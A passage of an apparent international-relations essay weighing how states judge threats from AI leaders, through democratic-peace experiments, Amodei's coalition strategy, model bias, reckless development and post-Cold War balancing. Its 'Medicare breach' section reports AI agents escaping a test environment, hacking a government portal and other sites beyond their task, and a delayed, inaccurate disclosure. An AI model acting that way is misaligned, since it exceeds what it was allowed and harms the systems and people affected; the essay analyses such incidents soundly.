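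The word "democracy" may also have made respondents assume other things about the country. Brian Rathbun, Christopher Parker and Caleb Pomeroy argued in 2025 that Americans hear "democracy" and imagine a mostly white population, and that race explains the result. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, replied by dividing the effect of democracy into two parts:

total effect = α × β + γ

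Here α is how much the word "democracy" changes a belief about the country, β is how much that belief changes support for war, and γ is democracy's remaining effect on that support. If either α or β is zero, the belief explains none of democracy's effect. Tomz and Weeks found little evidence of either effect for beliefs about race. In an earlier survey, people described the imaginary country in their own words, and coders found no mention of skin colour in hundreds of answers. In experiments by critics of Tomz and Weeks, respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country than a mostly white one.

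The same formula can estimate how much of the effect comes through beliefs about a country's conduct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that calling a country a democracy raises the share of people who think it has kept its treaties by 30 percentage points, and that believing this lowers support for a strike by 20 points. The indirect effect is then 0.3 × 20, or 6 points, almost half of the difference in Britain. Respondents would have been using regime type to guess at conduct they knew nothing about. If so, ideology should matter most when a country has little record, and less once other governments have watched it for years.

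### Experiments on power and identity

Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero (2007), in *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception*, tested the effects of both power and identity in three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States. Participants perceived more threat when their own side was militarily weak, as realists expect, and less when they shared an identity with the other side. In two of the three experiments, the effect of power depended on identity.

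Walt could accept both results, since his theory includes power and perceived intent. They are more of a problem for a theory based on power alone. Shared identity also made participants more willing to cooperate on economic policy. Buying another country's AI is more like that kind of cooperation than like bombing its nuclear plant. But identity is broader than ideology. Two peoples can share a language or religion while their governments hold opposite principles, as in the two Koreas.

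### From public opinion to government policy

Ordinary people do not choose alliances, and laboratory participants know that nothing will happen to them. Surveys of politicians can help test whether the public's views matter. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) gave members of Israel's parliament a hypothetical crisis and varied what they read about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and expected serious political damage if they ignored the public. This shows how opinion can affect policy in one democracy, though a parliamentarian answering a survey has less to lose than a cabinet in a real crisis.

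The evidence from China is harder to interpret. The norms-based version of democratic peace theory, which tries to explain why democracies rarely fight each other, assumes that life in a liberal democracy, unlike life under autocracy, makes people more peaceful (Bakker 2020, *The microfoundations of normative democratic peace theory*). But the survey experiment in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* found that Chinese respondents were also less willing to attack a democracy than an autocracy. This suggests that people may see democracies as less dangerous even without living in one. It also conflicts with the simplest version of ideological distance, in which citizens of an autocracy would fear democracies more. Other survey evidence from China shows no clear preference either way once respondents know whether the United Nations has approved the use of force.

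This result is compatible with Haas's theory because the theory concerns leaders. A member of the Politburo could lose far more from democracy than an ordinary Chinese citizen, who may have nothing to lose. Survey experiments on the public are therefore better evidence about how democracies see autocracies than about how autocratic rulers see democracies.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an AI strategy based on regime type in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and limiting its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering to share AI's benefits with more and more countries if they supported its strategy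 of promoting democracy. Eventually its remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

Amodei reasons that AI could help autocrats watch their citizens and stay in power, and that nothing in the technology guarantees democracy will win. For other democracies, the experiments give this argument some support, since people tend to find a democracy less threatening. If regime type is also a reliable guide to conduct, a democratic lead would be safer for those democracies than an authoritarian one.

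Beijing would see the same proposal very differently. Because it combines a plan for military superiority with the aim of spreading democracy, China would perceive a greater threat from both the coalition's offensive capability and its intentions. The Communist Party could do little to reassure the coalition by behaving better, because the coalition objects to the party's form of rule. A secondary autocracy that accepted the bargain would gain access to AI but strengthen a movement that might replace its rulers.

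Chinese officials describe American technology policy in these terms. In February 2023 the foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, whose section on technological hegemony accuses Washington of monopolising advanced technology, suppressing Chinese companies and attaching the labels of democracy and human rights to technical questions to justify a blockade. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to keep other countries from developing AI.

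These statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because they are partly meant to win over other countries. They also came after the chip controls of October 2022, so American conduct alone could explain the complaint. Document No. 9, an internal party directive of April 2013, warned officials against constitutional democracy, a free press and other Western ideas that could weaken the party's rule. Because the party leadership wrote it for members nine years before the chip controls, it is good evidence that fear of subversion came first. Amodei's strategy could give Chinese leaders a reason to expect subversion through AI, though it would not have created the fear.

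### Political values inside the models

AI models answer questions about history and politics, so a country that imports a model may also import some of its maker's views. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. The US government's 2025 AI plan calls for leading open models "founded on American values". Foreign governments therefore know from both leading states' own statements that politics is meant to influence these systems.

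In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked a range of models to describe well-known political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Western and non-Western models differed in how favourably they described people involved in geopolitical conflicts, and the same model could describe a person more favourably in English than in Chinese, or the reverse. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI chose which narratives to test, so the figure does not measure political bias in general.

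To a ruler who fears subversion, a popular foreign chatbot is like a foreign broadcaster that can talk to each citizen separately. A government can block a chatbot, as China blocks ChatGPT, or retrain a model whose weights anyone can download. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. A country with few AI engineers would find retraining harder, and it could miss a bias that appears only on certain topics or in its own language. Its fear of a model's values would therefore also depend on how much it relied on that model.

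### Where ideology predicts badly

Democracies do not automatically trust American technology. In July 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 and blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, both times over the handling of personal data. OpenAI made changes and restored its service within about a month, while DeepSeek's operators replied that European law did not apply to them. The regulator treated the two companies differently because of how they responded, which supports conduct over ideology as an explanation for distrust.

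Some autocracies have welcomed American AI. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. G42 had already said it would phase out Chinese hardware. The Emirates are a federation of monarchies, but American forces help to protect them, and Washington was not asking their rulers to hold elections. In early 2011, Washington pressed Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, to begin handing over power during mass protests. Gulf rulers were alarmed, and in March Saudi and Emirati forces entered Bahrain to help its king against protesters. The ideological distance between the Gulf monarchies and the United States was much the same in 2011 and 2024, but Washington seemed more likely to act on it in 2011.

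Vietnam fits neither theory perfectly. Its Communist Party holds principles close to those of China's, yet China is the great power Vietnam most fears. In September 2023 Vietnam raised its relationship with the United States to its highest diplomatic level, a status China already had. But two months earlier the party leadership had issued an internal directive, later leaked, that warned of foreign influence as the country opened up. Vietnam wants American help partly because China is so near, but limits that help partly because of the party's ideology.

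A change of government can alter how others perceive a country while its power and location stay the same. The Pew Research Center found that across 12 countries the median share of people with confidence in the American president rose from 17% in 2020, under Donald Trump, to 75% in 2021, under Joe Biden. The United States was a democracy under both, so its form of government cannot explain the jump. Either people expected the country to act differently, or they were judging its leaders' values in more detail than regime type captures. Confidence in a president also does not show how safe people feel from his country, and none of America's treaty allies left their alliances with it during Trump's first term.

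In the Philippines, Chinese conduct began to move policy back toward the United States before the government changed. President Rodrigo Duterte, angry at American criticism of killings in his campaign against drugs, announced a "separation" from the United States during a visit to Beijing in 2016. But in 2021, after years of Chinese pressure in disputed waters, he restored an agreement on visiting American troops. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023.

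### When ideology adds something

Iran's revolution is one of the clearest cases in which ideology helped predict a threat. Under the Shah, Iran and Israel cooperated quietly against common Arab rivals. In February 1979 the new government broke off relations and gave Israel's diplomatic mission in Tehran to the Palestine Liberation Organization. Iran was no stronger or closer to Israel than before, and it had not yet begun arming groups that fought Israel. An observer who knew only the new government's principles could have predicted later hostile acts. Even so, Israel sold weapons to Iran in the 1980s because Iraq was then the more immediate danger.

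Ideology therefore seems most useful for prediction. It helps other states judge a new government that has no record yet, and it helps identify rulers who may fear a foreign state that has done nothing to them. It is a poor guide to which partner a state will choose when it faces immediate military danger, and it adds little once a leader has treated other states the same way for many years.

An AI leader may gain new abilities faster than it builds a record of using them. Other states would then rely more on ideology to judge those abilities than they do when judging older weapons. Researchers could test Haas's theory by comparing autocracies that are equally distant from the United States in ideology and equally dependent on its AI. The theory predicts that those with less secure rulers will restrict American chatbots more. If rulers' security at home made no difference, fear of subversion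 would be a weak explanation for the restrictions.

Another test could use the weeks between an American presidential election in November and the inauguration in January, when other governments know who the next president will be but that person has not yet made any policy. Researchers could survey foreign officials before the vote and again during those weeks, asking separately what they expect the next president to do, how far they share that person's principles, and how threatened they feel. If officials who expected the same policies felt more threatened the less they shared the next president's principles, expected conduct could not explain the difference.

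## Reckless AI development as a threat without hostile intent

Walt and Haas both explain why one government expects another to turn against it. But a state can also harm others without meaning to, if it builds something dangerous and handles it badly. Walt's fourth source of threat, aggressive intent, doesn't cover this case. A government using his list would score a careless state low on intent and might conclude that it was safe.

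Friendly states have done this kind of harm before. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and its radio operator died that September. Japan was an American ally, and the Americans had not meant to hurt the crew. Washington paid $2 million without accepting legal liability. Millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons, but Japan stayed in the alliance.

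### Malice, indifference and loss of control

A foreign AI system might damage a country's hospitals because of malice, indifference or loss of control. Malice means the state behind the system wanted the damage. Indifference means the state knew its systems could do harm abroad and went ahead because most of the harm would fall on other people. Loss of control means the system did something its operators never intended and perhaps could not stop, however much they cared about the hospitals.

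Real cases can combine indifference and loss of control. The size of the Bikini explosion was a failure of control, but the decision to test in waters where other countries fished was closer to indifference. Reckless development, meaning building or deploying AI with too little care for other states, is a form of indifference that makes loss of control more likely. Even a careful developer could lose control if the technology were hard enough to manage.

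*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) groups these dangers differently, counting harm by "malicious or incautious actors" as misuse and treating loss of control separately. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an eventual international halt to frontier AI. They rate a government-run American project to dominate AI as low in risk of misuse but high in risk of both war and loss of control. These ratings are their judgements, and they already considered loss of control the default outcome. But a guarded national project could plausibly keep its models away from terrorists without making them easier to control.

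### Expected harm from a rival and a friend

Suppose a secondary state faces a hostile but careful rival and a friendly but careless AI leader. Each year, the rival has a 1% chance of deliberately causing 100 units of harm, and the leader has a 3% chance of causing the same harm by accident.

| | Yearly chance | Size of harm | Expected harm per year | Chance of at least one such harm in ten years |
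|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, careful rival | 1% | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| Friendly, careless leader | 3% | 100 | 3 | 26% |

The friend is three times as dangerous as the rival by this measure, although the state would probably regard the rival as its enemy. The rival would be equally dangerous if it became three times as likely to strike.

Expected harm leaves out some of what makes an enemy more frightening than an accident. An enemy can choose the worst moment to attack, or use the threat of attack to extract concessions without carrying it out. Expected harm is also much harder to estimate for accidents with a new technology than for attacks, because governments have long experience of judging whether a neighbour is preparing for war. But a government that ignored the 3% because it could not measure it precisely would be treating it as zero.

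### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

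Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records.

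OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email the government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the email the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, so nine days of the delay occurred within the Australian government. OpenAI also wrote in the email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it published an account that, according to IT-Online's summary, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

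The breach was one of several that year. OpenAI found it while reviewing old training runs, after its agents had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic's agents had also hacked other organisations' websites, though the company told the inquiry it had found no cases involving the Australian government. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May.

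These cases all involve American companies, but that is poor evidence that Chinese developers are more careful. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if the company had not reported it. A developer that had the same accident and kept quiet would appear to have a clean record.

### How Australia responded

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The review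 also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that fail to take reasonable precautions and whose models then do harm.

Such an offence would suit careless development because prosecutors would not have to show that the company wanted the harm. But much of this was still a plan. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the recommendation on mandatory reporting asks the government to "consider" it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

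Australia did not distance itself from the United States. Its government still wanted American AI companies to invest, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles argued that Australia had to engage with them to influence the technology. On 21 September Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) says the government used the breach to strengthen its case for joining. The countries acted together against a danger, but they targeted a technology rather than the country that leads in it.

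Australia excluded Huawei in 2018 without any finding of harm, but when an American company's agent broke into a government system, Australia asked for better reporting. This contrast supports Walt, because beliefs about intent probably explain much of the difference. If a Chinese model had entered the same portal, many Australian officials would have suspected espionage, and Beijing would have struggled to prove them wrong. But Albanese described the direct effects as minor, so the case does not show what Australia would do after a serious accident.

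The annual cyber threat report from Australia's security agency, published in October, warned of "unintended actions of AI agents" as well as hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

### Why a race could endanger the winner

Competition between states can make developers careless even when each government would prefer caution. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would endanger every state in it, including the winner. It starts by assuming, as advocates of an American race do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

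If both assumptions are true, rivals have reason to attack a superintelligence project before it succeeds. A successful project would produce a system able to defeat any army, and that system would threaten its owner too if the owner lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman also think a decisive advantage would require very rapid progress, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Rapid progress would leave little time to develop methods of control, and racing states would move people and money away from that work. The few people controlling the system would also gain enormous power over their own country, which could end its democracy.

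They accept that a state might still choose to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds it, because that is the smaller risk.

A third country could judge the same figures differently. Suppose it does not care whether America or China dominates, and thinks a Chinese project would run the same 10% risk of losing control. An American project exposes it to a 10% chance of catastrophe, while American restraint exposes it to 20% of 10%, or 2%. Washington's decision to go ahead makes the country five times as likely to suffer a catastrophe, although nobody wishes it harm. Taiwan, which has much more to fear from Chinese dominance, might agree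 with Washington.

Katzke and Futerman believe that states can escape the race because it is a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, reverses the 2 and the 0, but their explanation requires this version.) If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%, so verification would not have to be close to perfect.

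That result depends on a state gaining little by racing alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other did. Leaders who think they can control superintelligence may well value winning alone that highly, so the argument is weakest for those most inclined to race.

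The assumptions, which Katzke and Futerman adopt for the sake of argument rather than defend, are also open to doubt. A government that doubts AI will bring a decisive advantage can still compete for economic growth or better cyber defences. Their hope for verification depends on a superintelligence project being easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but companies that aim at superintelligence also sell their models to the public. Katzke and Futerman concede that developers could make detection harder by spreading training across many sites.

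Even if claims about superintelligence are wrong, competition could still lead to smaller accidents, because one country's developers can release a poorly tested system to stay ahead of another's. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had no decisive military advantage.

### Chernobyl and the duty to prevent harm

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 is the best-known case of a great power endangering other states by accident. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening. The physical harm was far greater than in the Medicare case, but Sweden could detect the radiation without Soviet help.

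Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments, including the Soviet one, had adopted a convention requiring states to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect others. European states did not form a new alliance against the Soviet Union. After it collapsed, Western countries helped pay for safety improvements at Soviet-designed reactors. The European Union (EU) also required Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close certain reactors as a condition of membership. These measures addressed the source of the danger, but the EU had this leverage only because those countries wanted to join.

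International law already required states to take some care. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged farms in Washington State. A state can therefore be liable for failing to control a firm. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The duty is usually one of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable precautions but not to guarantee that no harm occurs.

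In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, proposed articles on preventing cross-border harm. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which fits the careless leader in the example. But they apply only to harm through physical consequences. They might cover an AI agent that caused a reactor to fail, but probably not one that copied a ministry's files. The articles are not a treaty, and no state brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, so a victim of an AI accident could not count on compensation.

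American precautions in 2026 relied partly on voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord. Other governments might take it as a sign that Washington recognises the danger, but it gives them no power to inspect a company or stop a dangerous test.

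### What other states can do about carelessness

An alliance deters an attack by making a potential attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Nobody chooses to have an accident, so an alliance could only deter the decisions that make accidents likely, and only if its members could observe those decisions and were willing to penalize them.

A counter-coalition might even increase the danger. In the earlier example, the secondary state faces an expected harm of 4 a year, 1 from the rival and 3 from the leader. Suppose it joins the leader, and their alliance halves the chance of an attack by the rival. The expected harm from the rival falls to 0.5. But if the rival's response makes the leader hurry and raises its chance of an accident from 3% to 4%, the expected harm from the leader rises to 4, and the total to 4.5. Joining the rival against the leader could also make the leader hurry.

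Other responses suit carelessness better. Early notification gives the victim time to limit the damage from an accident, though it does not prevent the accident. If it reduced the harm of each accident from 100 to 60, the leader's expected harm would fall from 3 to 1.8. After its apology, OpenAI reported another hack to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Even 48 hours would be too slow if an agent were disabling a power grid. The same applies to notice between governments, such as through the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing have agreed to create.

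Inspection could reduce the chance of an accident if a leading state were willing to risk exposing its secrets. A slowdown would allow more time for testing, but it would protect a third country less if the other leading state took over the lead and was equally careless. Sabotage could also slow a project, but it might cause the loss of control that other states fear.

A secondary state has some leverage over companies that want its customers, land and electricity. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships in large Australian data centres that were awaiting government approval. Australia could make approval depend on better reporting. The article also warns that tougher rules could add to tension with Washington, which had already objected to Australian regulation of social media.

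A secondary state can also gain influence by joining the leader. As a partner, it might get early access to models for testing and a say in when the leader releases them. If this lowered the leader's chance of an accident from 3% to 2%, and the partnership also halved the rival's chance of attacking, the secondary state's total expected harm would fall from 4 to 2.5. This would look like bandwagoning if the leader was the source of the threat, but the secondary state would be trying to make the leader more careful. The arrangement fails if the leader hears its partner's concerns but doesn't act on them.

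Any state can also strengthen its own networks, as Kwon advised Australian organisations to do. This is a form of internal balancing, and it helps against both enemy intruders and a friendly company's misbehaving agents.

### A fifth source of threat or evidence about intent

Carelessness is some evidence of a state's intent. A leading state that keeps running dangerous tests after other countries have complained shows that it places little value on their safety, and they might reasonably wonder what else it would do to them. The response to a first accident reveals much more than the accident does. OpenAI's month-long delay in reporting a breach it had found was better evidence of its attitude towards Australia than the breach itself, which nobody at the company had ordered.

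Some of the danger remains, however, even if intent is certain. Even if every government knew that a leading state meant well, they would be safer if its systems had a 1% chance of causing a disaster than if they had a 3% chance. Friendship also offers less protection against an accident than against an attack. A state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving an aggressor what it wants, but a runaway system may damage allies as readily as enemies. Offensive capability does not account for this risk either, since two states with equally powerful systems can differ greatly in how well they control them.

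These are good reasons to count recklessness as a separate source of threat, but adding a source makes a theory that critics already consider too flexible even harder to test. To measure recklessness separately from alignment, researchers could record how many tests a developer runs with live internet access, how quickly it reports incidents, and whether independent inspectors can examine its systems. They would also have to allow for secrecy, because an honest developer looks worse than one that hides its accidents.

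States may fear a leading state's recklessness without changing their alliances. After Bikini, Chernobyl and the Medicare breach, governments mostly sought compensation, warning or regulation, and did not change sides. A worse accident, or repeated accidents by a leading state that refused to change, might produce a different response. Researchers could test for an effect on alliances by comparing states that trust the leading state's intentions equally but differ in how exposed they are to its mistakes. If the more exposed states were no more likely to move away from it, recklessness would help explain what states fear but not whom they choose as allies.

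## Why few states allied against the United States after the Cold War

A state can fear a leading power, for its malice or carelessness, without joining an alliance against it. The main modern example is the United States, which was far stronger than any other state for more than thirty years after the Soviet collapse of 1991 but faced no broad counter-coalition. People who expect a state that leads in AI to avoid such a coalition can cite this precedent, but its implications depend on why other states held back.

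Political scientists call a system with one dominant power unipolar. Waltz expected other states to balance against that power. *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2005) recounts that scholars in the early 1990s argued about when rival great powers would return. By about 2000, scholars were asking why no coalition had appeared, and after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, they asked whether one was forming more subtly.

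### The size of the American lead

Walt's *American Primacy* (2002) reports that the United States produced about a quarter of the world's goods and services at the start of the century, more than twice as much as Japan, the next largest economy. It spent more on defence than the next nine countries combined, and seven of those nine were its close allies. In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), the political scientist T. V. Paul reports that the United States accounted for more than 47% of the world's military spending in 2004–05 and 60% of spending on military research. The historian Paul Kennedy, who had warned in 1987 that the country was overstretched, wrote in 2002 that "nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power," according to *Preserving American Primacy*, a paper released by the Pentagon.

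In the years Paul examined, Russia, China, India, France and Germany neither formed a military alliance against the United States nor armed heavily to match it. NATO grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024. This record counts against Waltz's prediction and fits Walt's theory better, since the United States was distant and many governments thought it fairly friendly. The record does not show how much each of these factors mattered.

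### Restraint and institutions

G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, argues that the United States made its power acceptable by tying itself to institutions such as NATO and the United Nations. These institutions gave weaker states a say in American decisions and made it harder for the United States to break its promises. In return, they accepted American leadership. The openness of American politics also helped, because foreign governments could follow debates in Congress and lobby its members.

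NATO's history after the Cold War fits this account. The alliance stayed together after losing the enemy it had faced for forty years, and former Soviet allies asked to join it. But Poland and Estonia also feared Russia, so they might have wanted American protection even if the United States had been less restrained.

Walt was less confident that others saw the United States as benign. In *Taming American Power* (2005), he observes that Americans often assume their role in the world is benevolent, while other states increasingly worry about American dominance and look for ways to counter it or use it for their own ends. He had warned in 2002 that other countries' sympathy after the September 2001 attacks would disappear if the United States came to look like the aggressor.

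The invasion of Iraq was a partial test of that warning. The United States attacked without UN Security Council approval, and several allies, including France, Germany and Canada, refused to take part. Arab public opinion was even more hostile. In a 2004 Zogby poll of six Arab countries, fewer than 10% of respondents approved of American policy on Iraq, the Palestinians or Arabs in general. Yet no ally changed sides, and Brooks and Wohlforth note that France and Germany were working to repair relations even before George W. Bush won re-election in 2004.

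A defender of Ikenberry could answer that one war against an isolated dictator does not cancel half a century of cooperation. That is reasonable, but it means that a leading state with a good record can commit a serious breach without provoking a coalition. Paul reports that many potential allies did withhold troops because the UN had not approved the war. A leading state's conduct may therefore affect how willingly other states help it well before it affects whether they ally against it.

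### Distance and the fear of conquest

Other states may have cared less about how the United States behaved than about whether it could conquer them. John Mearsheimer, an American realist, applies his version of balance-of-power theory only to great powers that share a continent. In his view, American allies became more independent after the Cold War because they feared that Washington would abandon them, not that it would dominate them. Levy and Thompson's record of leading sea powers also supports this explanation.

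Paul gives several reasons why the next strongest states did not fear conquest. Some had nuclear weapons. The United States gave no material support to separatists in China, India or Russia. The American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan had shown that local resistance could defeat an occupying superpower. The United States also had little use for more territory, because it could get most of what it needed through trade.

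A few governments did have reason to expect an attack. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander argue in *Waiting for Balancing* (2005) that American strategy threatened only a small number of regimes and terrorist groups. Of those regimes, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and Iran armed militias that fought American troops in Iraq. Their behaviour supports the idea that fear of invasion drives balancing. But Bush had called both countries part of an "axis of evil" in 2002, so they could also have been reacting to hostile intent.

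China, by contrast, was weaker than the United States but much closer to other Asian states. War on the Rocks' *China's Rise and (Under?) Balancing in the Indo-Pacific* (2019) reports that military spending was growing faster in Asia than in nearly any other region and that six of the world's ten largest arms importers were Asian. The essay takes this as evidence that China's neighbours were balancing, but also asks why they had not tried harder to contain China.

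This explanation does not easily account for Canada and Mexico, which border the United States and could not stop an American invasion, yet sought no ally against it. The United States was also not entirely offshore, since by Walt's count it had about 200,000 troops in Europe and Asia. Most were there with the host's consent, however, so the host could tell them to leave, which would not have worked on an invading army. In 1991, the Philippine Senate rejected a new lease for the large American naval base at Subic Bay, and American forces left the following year.

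### Whether the United States was too strong to oppose

Balancing may also have looked futile. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was an American failure to stay involved in the world. In his account, the United States was so far ahead that other states could not match it by forming alliances. An alliance produces less usable power than a single state with the same resources, because its members disagree about strategy and leave the burden to one another. A country that tried to catch up alone would alarm its neighbours long before it could challenge the United States, and those neighbours would probably seek American help.

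If the United States accounted for 47% of world military spending, a coalition that wanted to match it would have needed about 89% (47/53) of all other military spending. That was impossible without America's own allies. By 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the American share at 37%, so a coalition would have needed about 59% (37/63) of the rest. China and Russia together spent a little under half as much as the United States.

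Paul doubts that a coalition needed to match American power. He argues that rough equality is often enough in the nuclear age, and he sees no clear reason why Russia and China together could not have achieved it. One critic raises a similar objection in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange in the magazine Foreign Affairs about later work by Brooks and Wohlforth. The critic argues that a country can influence major international decisions with a sufficient amount of "good enough" technology, and that America's technological lead might not decide a war with China.

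The idea that states saw resistance as futile also fits badly with how America's allies behaved. A government that feared the United States but thought resistance hopeless would at least want American troops to leave. Walt observed that allies in Europe and Asia resented American dominance but did not want the troops to go. Futility better explains the behavior of Russia and China, which openly disliked American dominance but did little about it for many years.

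### Balancing that was slow or disguised

Some scholars thought that balancing was coming. Christopher Layne, an American political scientist, predicted in 1993 that new great powers would rise to challenge the United States, and he defended the prediction in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006). A state that cannot yet compete militarily may build up its economy and technology first, which he calls economic prebalancing. China's rise could therefore be his forecast coming true late. But states want to grow richer for many reasons, so growth alone is not evidence of balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth also object that Layne allowed up to fifty years for the challengers to appear, which makes the forecast very hard to refute.

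Others argued that states had already begun balancing by diplomatic means. *Soft balancing* means trying to restrain a powerful state without arming against it or forming a military alliance. *Soft Balancing against the United States* (Pape 2005) describes how states could use international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to delay and frustrate American plans. Pape warns that this could lead to conventional or "hard" balancing if the Bush administration continues its aggressive unilateral policies.

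Paul expects soft balancing when a leader's behaviour is worrying but does not yet endanger other major powers' sovereignty, when the leader provides economic and security benefits that others cannot replace, and when it cannot easily retaliate. One of his examples is the Kosovo crisis of 1999. Russia and China opposed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, partly because they feared it would set a precedent for intervention in Chechnya or Xinjiang. Their Security Council resolution to stop the bombing failed by twelve votes to three.

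His other example is opposition to the invasion of Iraq. France, Germany and Russia demanded more time for weapons inspections and declared on 5 March 2003 that they would not let a resolution authorising force pass. In NATO, France and Germany delayed American proposals to help defend Turkey. President Jacques Chirac also won the support of 52 African countries at a summit in Paris. The opponents denied the invasion international approval but did not stop it.

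Brooks and Wohlforth reject this interpretation. They argue that an action counts as soft balancing only if a state takes it because American power threatens its security. A state might instead obstruct Washington, they argue, because of economic interest, regional security, disagreement with a particular policy, or domestic politics. To tell these apart from balancing, they ask whether the action could have constrained American power and whether the government was willing to give up anything else for it.

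Their evidence on Iraq is strong. German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was behind in the polls in 2002 and needed antiwar voters to win re-election. Turkey's government supported letting American troops invade from its territory. More members of parliament voted for the proposal than against it, but 19 abstentions left it three votes short of the required majority. Russia had a $12 billion oil contract and about $8 billion in Iraqi debt at stake, and it continued to cooperate with Washington on other matters.

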